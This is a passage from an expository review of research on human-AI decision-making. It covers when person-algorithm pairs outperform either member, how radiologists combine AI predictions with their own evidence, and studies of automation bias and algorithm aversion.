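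The result depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm, because double counting the shared information reduces accuracy more than the new information improves it, and the pair is best only with a stronger AI. With heavy overlap, the pair is never best, and the better choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. In every version of the model, the AI alone is eventually best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it. That conclusion is mathematical rather than observed, and it assumes that the person's information does not improve as well.

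### When synergy is impossible

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, identify conditions under which no pair can achieve synergy. They divide cases into kinds so that the person and the algorithm each have a constant average error within a kind. They assume that the pair's error on each kind lies between those of its members. A weight between 0 and 1 can then describe the pair's performance on that kind, with 1 meaning that the pair matches the person and 0 that it matches the algorithm.

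In the example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The patients are split evenly between two kinds, and the numbers are the average errors of the doctor and the algorithm, in grades.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the doctor | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of patient | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second kind of patient | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
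| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The pair achieves synergy here, even though the doctor gets a quarter of the weight on patients whom the algorithm grades far better, because the doctor and the algorithm have such different strengths. Donahue and colleagues also give a version with milder differences, in which the doctor is off by 1 and 0.5 grades and the algorithm by 0.35 and 0.65. The solo averages and the weights are the same as before, but the pair is now off by an average of 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone.

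The general condition, for an algorithm that is better on average, is

(h̄ − ā) × w̄ < Cov(w, a − h)

Here h and a are the errors of the person and the algorithm on a given kind of case, w is the weight on the person, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the average error added by giving weight to someone who is worse on average. The covariance on the right is large when the person gets more weight in the cases where the algorithm does worse than the person. In the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the covariance is 0.175, so the pair's average error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's.

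Donahue and colleagues show that synergy is impossible in three situations, which the formula helps to explain. The covariance is zero if each party's error is the same on every kind of case, or if the weight never changes. If one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, giving weight to the other cannot reduce the error below the better party's. An algorithm that outperforms doctors on all patients may still improve the doctors' results, but no pair that fits these assumptions will outperform the algorithm alone.

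A pair can be more accurate than its better member even when the person and the algorithm both do worse on the same cases, as they may on blurred scans. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which the doctor is off by 1.48 grades on one kind of patient and 0.02 on the other, while the algorithm is off by 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights as before, the pair is again off by only 0.45.

These results cover only cases where the pair's error lies between those of its members. The averaged house price is not such a case, because the two errors were in opposite directions and cancelled out. Fixed weights can sometimes produce synergy when applied to each party's estimate, but never when applied to each party's error.

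Under these assumptions, synergy also affects fairness, because at least one kind of patient must gain nothing from the addition of the algorithm. If every kind did better with the pair than with the doctor alone, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every kind, and synergy would be impossible. With perfect choice, the patients who gain nothing would still get the doctor's result. But in the table, the error in grades for patients of the second kind rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues point out that this matters most when the kinds line up with race, sex or income.

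### A theorem about fixed rules

In these examples somebody knows which party to favour on which patients. In practice a doctor may have only their own estimate of the probability and the software's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether any fixed rule can safely turn such estimates into a yes-or-no answer. They considered two or more members whose probabilities are all calibrated. Each member alone answers yes above 50 percent and no below it. The rule might, for instance, average the probabilities or follow the most confident member, the one whose probability is furthest from 50 percent.

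A rule is *reliable* here if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member in every possible set of cases. This is a weak requirement, because the rule need not match the better member. A rule is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the answer of one particular member as long as every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. (If that member gives a probability of exactly 50 percent, the rule may answer either way, but always the same way.) The theorem is that every reliable rule is non-collaborative, so a rule that never does worse than the worst member must in effect always defer to the same member, except when another member is completely certain.

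A set of 15 cases shows what can go wrong. The table lists the probabilities given by members A and B, and its last two columns show how many cases have a yes outcome in each of two hypothetical scenarios.

| Cases | A's probability | B's probability | Yes in the first world | Yes in the second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
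| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

In the first world, A gives a probability of 0.9 in ten cases, of which nine are a yes, and 0.4 in five cases, of which two are a yes. A is therefore calibrated, and so is B, which has the same record. Each alone is right in 12 of the 15 cases, or 80 percent. Following the more confident member means answering yes in both cases where they disagree, because 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.4 is, and both answers are wrong. The rule is right in all nine cases where both members give 0.9 and in two of the four where both give 0.4. It therefore scores 11 of 15, or 73 percent, which is worse than either member alone, even though both are calibrated and the rule is sensible.

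Answering no whenever A and B disagree would fix the problem in the first world, scoring 13 of 15. In the second world, A and B give exactly the same probabilities as in the first, are just as well calibrated and are again each right in 12 cases. But the correct answer in both disagreements is now yes, so answering no scores 11 and following the more confident member scores 13. The two worlds cannot be told apart from either member's separate record. Always following A safely scores 12 in both worlds, but it makes no use of B.

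Calibration doesn't help because it applies to all the cases that A estimates at 0.9 taken together, whatever B's estimates are. Among those that B estimates at 0.4, the share that turn out to be a yes can be anything from none to all.

The proof extends this idea to every rule that sometimes goes against A and sometimes against B. Peng and colleagues start with an occasion when the rule goes against A. They construct a set of cases in which the rule's answer on that occasion is wrong, and add other cases that keep both members calibrated. The rule does worse than A in this set and no better than B. They then construct a second set with A and B exchanged. In a mixture of the two sets, the rule does worse than both members.

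Peng and colleagues prove that no uniform rule that depends only on the members' accuracy is safe everywhere. Their theorem doesn't show how often such rules fail in practice, which would require data on how many real clinics resemble the first world. Following the more confident member achieves synergy in the second world, so Campagner and colleagues go too far when they read the theorem as showing that synergy is generally impossible for these rules.

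The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored by the percentage that are right. Peng and colleagues note that if the score is instead the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, averaging the members' probabilities is never worse than the worst member. In the first world, A and B each have an average squared error of 0.140, and averaging their probabilities lowers it to 0.132, so the combination shows synergy. Yet converting the averaged probabilities into yes-or-no answers gets only 11 of 15 correct. Averaging can therefore improve a hospital's risk estimates in the same cases where it would worsen its admissions decisions.

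### What escapes the theorem

Combining judgments can improve accuracy when their errors are independent. If three jurors are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time. This is an instance of the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. But a doctor and a program that read the same blood test and heart tracing will tend to err on the same cases.

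A more practical solution is to keep a joint record of what both members predicted in the same cases and what then happened. In the 15-case example, only this record could show which world A and B are in, and a hospital would need many more than two disagreements before it could trust the pattern. Some systems use such a record to assign each case to one member, while others merge both members' answers. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method that learns how to combine a person's and an AI's sets of plausible answers, and reports that the combined sets outperform those of either alone.

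The theorem's exception suggests a third arrangement, in which one member decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. A doctor who discovers that the blood sample came from a different patient can safely overrule the software. Being 95 percent sure is not enough, because when the doctor is that sure and the software disagrees, the doctor may usually be wrong. The guarantee holds only if the doctor is never wrong when certain, which isn't true of real doctors. If such mistakes are rare, however, they should reduce accuracy only slightly.

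Contextual information can help too. The doctor who knows about the patient's kidney disease knows why she and the software disagree, so she can treat the disagreement differently from another with the same two numbers. In Campagner and colleagues' framework, the final decision can depend on the circumstances of the case as well as on the two answers.

People often have no record of how accurate an AI is when the model or the task is new. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study forecasters who know their own accuracy and how the AI's forecasts relate to theirs, but have only a lower limit for how well the AI tracks the truth. They look for ways of using the AI that are certain to improve on the person's own forecasts, which would guarantee human augmentation but not synergy.

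Such a guarantee exists if the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors tend to go the same way, it exists only when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The more errors they share, the better the AI has to be, or the worse the person. By contrast, someone who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth could benefit from any information in them that was new.

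Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Part of the higher correlation is probably unavoidable, because unexpected outcomes make both human and model forecasts wrong.

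Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Telling it to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the second was the only negative correlation any instruction produced. Even in that case, adding the model's forecasts reduced the squared error by only about 6 percent compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. They conclude that developers may have to train models specifically to supply what people lack.

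### The dispute over synergy as a standard

Because synergy is so hard to achieve, some researchers doubt that it is the right goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that it cannot by itself be the gold standard for pairs. They say the concept has little theory behind it, because the usual explanation, that the two members have different information and abilities, does not explain how a pair turns two answers into one. Researchers can also establish synergy only once the right answers are known, so it cannot help a doctor decide whether to trust the software about a current patient.

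They also object that synergy is purely relative. If a person and an AI are each right 55 percent of the time and together are right 58 percent of the time, the pair has synergy, though nobody should rely on it. A pair can also be more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups of patients. Finally, synergy is all or nothing, so a pair that gains half a point by doubling the time spent on each case counts just as much as one that gains ten points with no extra time or expense.

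The complaint about theory is the weakest of these, because the results of Donahue, Peng, Campagner and their colleagues do explain when combining two answers helps. Synergy is known only afterwards, but so is accuracy, and hospitals still want to know how accurate a test has been. The underlying worry is that a past result may not last, and Riedl and Weidmann give some reason for it. When they treated the questions in the Bansal data as a sample from a larger pool, they still found synergy for the two sentiment tasks but no longer for the logic problems. The participants also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI, so their results would probably change if its error rate changed.

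The objections about low absolute accuracy and about cost are harder to answer, and a manager who looked only at whether a pair had beaten both members would be badly informed. Ferrario and colleagues still propose to treat a history of synergy as one piece of evidence that a pair is reliable, alongside proper validation, training, monitoring and the like. They argue that synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, but a person who passed on its answers would still be part of a reliable system.

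Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a stricter test, at least for high-stakes decisions. The test compares the pair with whichever member did better in each case, rather than with the member who did better overall. In the 100-case example, the pair would have to beat 95 rather than 85. No pair can do this by choosing between its members' answers. Pairs that estimate quantities, such as house prices, can sometimes pass by producing an estimate better than either member's.

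If Ferrario's benchmark is used as a pass mark for yes-or-no decisions, a person who picked the right side in all 30 disagreements would fail, even though the pair made ten fewer mistakes than the algorithm alone. Campagner and colleagues, who keep the usual definition of synergy, consider it a realistic goal and point to the three clinical data sets that reached it. Ferrario's benchmark is more useful as an upper limit. The radiologists who read the knee scans finished 3 points behind the AI but 17 points behind perfect choice, and only the second comparison shows how much they could have gained by resolving every disagreement with the AI correctly.

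## Weighing the machine's estimate against one's own knowledge

The radiologists who read the knee scans chose between the AI's answer and their own about as well as chance. To do better, they needed to know how much the AI's answer should change their minds. Probability theory gives the exact amount for anyone who knows enough about both sources, and researchers can compare people's decisions with it to see where they go wrong.

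Amin and colleagues used a model to show that someone who updates beliefs correctly cannot do worse, on average, by seeing the AI's answer, because they could always ignore it. The answer can still mislead them in some cases. But if people do worse over many cases after seeing an AI's estimate, and they examined each case as carefully as before, they must have combined the estimate incorrectly with what they already knew.

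### Counting the same shadow twice

A radiologist checks a chest X-ray for a disease that is as likely to be present as absent, so the odds start at 1 to 1. She sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, so its *likelihood ratio* is 4. Multiplying the starting odds by 4 gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. An AI has analysed the same X-ray, and its output also favours the disease by 4 to 1.

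If the AI's output comes from something she could not see, such as a faint texture elsewhere in the lung, it may be independent evidence. If it is, she should multiply again, which gives 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the output comes from the same shadow, multiplying again would count the shadow twice, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

Double counting can change what happens to the patient. Suppose the treatment is so risky that it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 90 percent. At 80 percent the radiologist would rightly hold off, but after counting the shadow twice she puts the probability at 94 percent and treats. She would have made a better decision without the AI's output, even though there was nothing wrong with it.

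### Two errors in one equation

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how people combine the two sources with an equation adapted from the economist David Grether:

log O₂ = b × log L + d × log O₁

O₁ is the odds of disease the radiologist would give based on her own evidence, including what she knows about how common the disease is. L is the likelihood ratio of the AI's output, which is how many times more likely that output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. O₂ is the odds she gives after also seeing the AI's output. The weights b and d show how strongly she responds to the AI and to her own evidence, respectively. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers, so when both weights are 1, O₂ equals L times O₁, as in the example.

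*Automation neglect* means giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own evidence, so that b is smaller than d. If the AI's evidence is independent and the radiologist uses b = 0.5 and d = 1, she treats the AI's likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were its square root, 2. She ends up with odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent, instead of the correct 94 percent. Agarwal and colleagues call the opposite error, where b is larger than d, *automation bias*, though psychologists use that term more broadly.

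*Signal dependence neglect* means treating the AI's output as independent of one's own evidence when it isn't, which leads to the wrong value of L. To get L right, the radiologist has to consider only patients whose X-rays look to her like this one, and ask how much more likely the AI's output is among those with the disease than among those without it. If the AI's output reflects only the shadow she has already seen, L is 1, its logarithm is zero, and her odds don't change. A radiologist who neglects the dependence instead uses the ratio for patients in general, which is 4.

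### Why underweighting alone does no harm

A person who uses the correct L and d = 1, but gives the AI a weight between 0 and 1, always moves her estimate in the right direction and never too far. If her estimate crosses the treatment threshold, the correct estimate is on the same side. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for every threshold and every combination of evidence. In the example with independent evidence, she stops at 89 percent and withholds a treatment she ought to give, as she would have done without the AI.

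The proof depends on d being exactly 1. If seeing the AI's output also makes the radiologist discount her own evidence (d below 1), she can do worse than she would without the AI. With d = 0.88, an output that carried no information would lower her estimate from 80 percent to 77, which could take her below a decision threshold.

Ignoring the dependence between the AI's estimate and one's own can do harm whatever their weights, as long as both are above zero. The radiologist can overshoot, as she does when she counts the shadow twice, or she can move in the wrong direction. Suppose 15 percent of patients have a certain condition, and a calibrated AI gives one patient a 30 percent chance of having it. Considered alone, that output is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, because 30 percent is twice the usual rate. But the radiologist has already seen a suspicious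 shadow and put the probability at 50 percent. The AI usually gives patients with shadows like that a figure higher than 30 percent, so this output is evidence against the condition. Perhaps only 40 percent of such patients turn out to have it. A radiologist who treats the output as independent and gives it full weight raises her estimate to 71 percent when she should have lowered it to 40.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

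Amin and colleagues assume that people double count. To test whether professionals do, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The researchers varied whether they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

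The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each of a range of conditions. The clinical history added contextual information, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Such details can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

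To measure updating, the researchers needed to know what the same radiologist would think of the same patient with and without the AI. They therefore used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
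- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York provided the reference answers. They read every X-ray with the patient's history, and a condition counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50 percent. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

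The participants seem to have worked much as they would in a clinic. They agreed with the experts about as often as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78 percent of the radiologists. Combining the radiologists' unaided estimates with the AI's in a statistical formula raised the score to 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information missing from the AI's.

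Showing the radiologists the AI's predictions nevertheless did not improve their accuracy on average. Without the AI or the clinical history, their probabilities were off by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Seeing the AI's predictions raised this error by 0.3 points, well within the range of chance, and made readings about 4 percent slower. The clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant improvement. Seeing the AI's predictions closed 18 percent of the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's, so they had not ignored the predictions.

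### Where the AI helped and where it hurt

The average effect was nearly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when it put the probability of a condition below 20 percent, but worsened them when it gave a probability in the uncertain middle of the range. The predictions also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent.

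The radiologists' losses when the AI's predictions were uncertain show that they made errors in combining the evidence. They could see that a prediction was uncertain, and someone who updated correctly would do at least as well with such predictions as without them. An average gain of zero would not by itself show such errors, because it could mean that the AI had nothing to add.

To identify the errors, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how someone would fare if they treated the AI's output as fully independent. The changes below are in percentage points of error, so a negative number is an improvement.

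| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change for the radiologists | Change under correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The radiologists improved only in the group where ignoring the dependence between the AI's estimate and their own does no harm. The results for the three groups, weighted by each group's share, average +0.2 points, so the AI appears to have no effect overall. Correct updating would have reduced the error by nearly 8 points, about a third. Some of that reduction may have little to do with the AI, because the researchers fitted their model of correct updating to the experts' answers, and this fitting probably also corrects faults in the radiologists' own estimates.

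Agarwal and colleagues then fitted three versions of the equation to the data. The version in which radiologists neglect dependence fitted best, with a misfit statistic of about 3, against 32 and 29 for the two that allow for dependence. Its weights were 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own evidence, so the radiologists also showed automation neglect.

With these weights, the radiologist in the first example would answer 83 percent. She should answer 94 percent if the AI's evidence is independent and 80 percent if it comes from the same shadow, so her answer is too low in the first case and slightly too high in the second. In the second case the two errors largely cancel, because giving the AI little weight limits the effect of double counting. They don't cancel when the update goes in the wrong direction. The radiologist who should have gone down from 50 percent to 40 would go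 up to 56.

The same mechanism explains why uncertain predictions did harm. The conditions were present in only about 15 percent of readings, so a prediction of 30 or 40 percent looks like evidence of disease when considered in isolation. On average, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, when they should have lowered them. They also lowered their estimates when the AI's were close to zero, so they were not simply revising upward for fear of missing a disease.

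### How firm the two diagnoses are

The evidence for neglected dependence is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own evidence were estimated by taking the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. When Agarwal and colleagues used calibrated versions of the unaided estimates instead, the weights became 0.60 and 0.64. The difference almost disappeared, but the version with neglected dependence still fitted much better than the others. Some of the apparent reluctance to use the AI may therefore come from errors in how radiologists express their own beliefs. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky similarly attributed underuse of the AI to overconfidence in one's own evidence.

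The form of the equation is also open to dispute. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 US residents judge whether people in photographs were over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation and let them revise. Participants revised their judgments most when the recommendation contradicted something they had been nearly certain of. Grether's equation predicts that near-certain beliefs change least, and two other rules fitted the answers better. These participants were lay people who saw only "over 21" or "under 21", while the radiologists saw a probability. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a more flexible equation on their own data and found that it implied nearly the same decisions. Even so, the 0.26 is best treated as a description of the radiologist experiment, and other tasks may well produce a different figure.

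The radiologists varied a good deal, and 48 percent did better with the AI than without it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for what explained the differences, using all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. On this broader set, with each reading scored as right or wrong, accuracy was 90.1 percent without the AI and 90.6 percent with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in calibration. That makes sense if people need to know how good their own evidence is to weigh it against a machine's. But the association was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a different measure of calibration, so it is only suggestive.

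### A better AI, another standard, more practice

CheXpert dates from 2019, and newer systems are more accurate. They can also read clinical notes, which would leave radiologists with less contextual information of their own and increase the overlap. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out what a stronger AI does for people who double count. They find that it can make such people less accurate when

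λ > 1 − β/2

where λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β is the weight the person gives to the AI. At full weight, this requires an overlap of more than half. At the radiologists' weight of 0.26, it requires more than 87 percent, so low trust offers some protection.

Their model also implies that people who double count do worse with the AI than alone only if the AI is less accurate than they are. The radiologists don't quite fit this prediction, since they gained nothing on average from an AI that outperformed most of them. Still, the model suggests that a much better AI would help radiologists even if they kept making the same errors, though they would remain less accurate than the AI alone.

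Kong and colleagues found that pattern in data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only 0.285 times the correct weight, close to the radiologists' figure. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people using it, and giving it the right weight would have recovered about 2.6 points. The data support the finding of automation neglect but provide little evidence about dependence, because they could not show how far people allowed for overlap. Both models are now old, but since people underweighted them too, it is hard to blame underweighting on CheXpert's particular faults.

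A second objection is that accuracy in the radiology experiment means agreement with five experts. Agarwal and colleagues had little alternative, because most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. But the claim that the AI outperforms most radiologists depends on this standard. When the researchers used the pooled opinion of the other participants instead, the AI dropped from the 78th percentile of radiologists to between the 43rd and the 48th.

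The lack of a large gain is a more robust finding. Under the alternative standards, showing the AI's predictions made readings anywhere from 0.6 points better to 1.9 points worse. The worst figure comes from a standard based on participants who had seen only the X-ray, which favours readings made without the AI.

The same standard also weakens the evidence that the clinical history helps. The five experts had read the history too, so the main result shows that it brings radiologists closer to experts who have the same information. A patient's symptoms and blood tests are probably useful for diagnosis, but this experiment cannot show directly that they bring radiologists closer to the truth.

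The participants also had little practice with this tool. They had studied fifty sample X-rays with its predictions and passed a short test on how it worked. About 60 percent had used other AI tools in radiology. The 33 who used it in four sessions over at least six weeks did not benefit more in later sessions. But that is a short time in a career, and clinicians sometimes find out whether a diagnosis was right.

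*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year the rate had fallen to 12 percent, and it then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned from seeing which flagged patients really had clots, or they may have begun to defer to the AI. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same, which does not distinguish between these explanations.

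Practice can evidently change how much weight radiologists give to an AI, but these figures don't show that they learned to allow for overlap. Correcting only the weight could make their estimates less accurate. In the example where both readings come from the same shadow, the weights from the experiment give 83 percent, close to the correct 80. A radiologist who learned to give the AI full weight but still treated its reading as independent would answer 94 percent.

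## Relying on the machine too much and too little

Many experiments ignore probabilities and record only whether a person follows the machine. People can follow it too often or too rarely, and psychologists have a name for each error.

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. A doctor makes an *error of commission* if the software in the emergency department displays "admit" and the doctor admits the patient even though the blood sample bears another patient's name. It is an *error of omission* if the software displays no warning and the doctor sends home a patient whose heart tracing plainly shows a heart attack. The opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results.

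Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, reserve the term "automation bias" for cases where a person makes a mistake by following a machine despite having contrary evidence within reach. By their definition, a pilot who obeys a false navigation instruction is biased if the flight instruments show a discrepancy, but not if nothing in the cockpit contradicts the instruction. They also exclude operators who had too much work to reasonably check. In the weak form of the bias, the person never looks at the contrary evidence, which resembles negligence. In the strong form, the person sees it and defers to the machine anyway.

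Reasonable doubt is hard to tell from algorithm aversion, because the definition of aversion depends on results. A doctor who has no record of the software's accuracy may sensibly hesitate to follow it, even if it later proves better than she is. One override that turns out badly doesn't prove much either. A doctor who overrides the software and discharges a patient because she knows about his kidney disease has a good reason, whatever happens next. The clearest evidence of unreasonable aversion comes from people who see an algorithm outperform them and still prefer their own judgment over a series of cases.

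### Simulated flights with a fallible aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, and they had to press the correct button for each of 100 events, which occurred when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges on their screen were always right, so they could use them to detect every mistake.

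Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated these results as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits. Yet the aided students did better overall:

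| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid's instruction wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. (Skitka does not give the second figure, but it follows from the others.) At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about 20 of the 100 events. The aid alone was correct on 88 events, almost exactly the score of the students who used it. The experiment therefore shows augmentation but hardly any synergy, although the map and gauges contained everything the students needed for a perfect score.

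The students underestimated the aid's accuracy on average, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain their errors. The aid announced 94 percent of events, and 94 percent of its instructions were correct, but the students' estimates of each figure averaged about 82 percent. Students who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (the correlation was 0.66). But they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

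Professional pilots make such errors too. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent did so. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues they had expected but that never appeared.

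### People who saw an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, documented the opposite error, relying on the machine too little, in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, people read eight facts about a former business student, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how successful the student had been compared with classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

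In the first study, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another group saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about the business students and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about the states. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better. Yet the 741 were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. For those who saw the model do better, the difference from people who had not seen it perform was statistically significant in three of the four studies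 that varied what people saw.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it placed 6. But they also expected to place 17 themselves, and people placed about 2. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the larger human errors lowered confidence in the human forecasts in only one.

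The participants' beliefs about learning may explain the difference. They rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have seen a person's errors as temporary and the model's as permanent. But people did not noticeably improve in the first study, where their average error was about 27 percentile points both during practice and when money was at stake.

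### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured reliance by how far people move towards advice. The *weight of advice* is

(final answer − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If someone first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 48, they have moved 8 of the possible 20, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.4. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

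In three experiments, all participants doing the same task received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers.

| Task | Weight when described as an algorithm's | Weight when described as people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
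| Predicting songs' chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. When 119 academic researchers, most of them probably specialists in judgment, tried to predict the result for romantic attraction, on average they expected the opposite, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

Preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's is not the same as giving it enough weight. If the errors in the guess and the advice are independent, and neither source tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

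s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's own errors and a is the typical size of the advisor's. Two equally good sources should each get 0.5. If the person is typically off by 10 and the algorithm by 5, the best weight is 100/125, or 0.8, so the person who moved from 40 to 48 relied on the algorithm too little. If the algorithm is typically off by 20, the best weight is 0.2, and the same person relied on it too much.

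Logg and colleagues made a similar comparison with 671 people. Some received advice from one earlier participant, chosen at random, and others from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 participants. On average, people gave the individual's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The researchers put the correct weights at 0.5 and 1, so people relied more on the algorithm than on the individual but underweighted it by more.

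### What could reconcile the findings

Logg and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier results, because their participants had not seen the algorithm err. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model err favoured it or were about evenly divided. On this account, people start out fairly willing to use algorithms and become less willing once they see them make mistakes.

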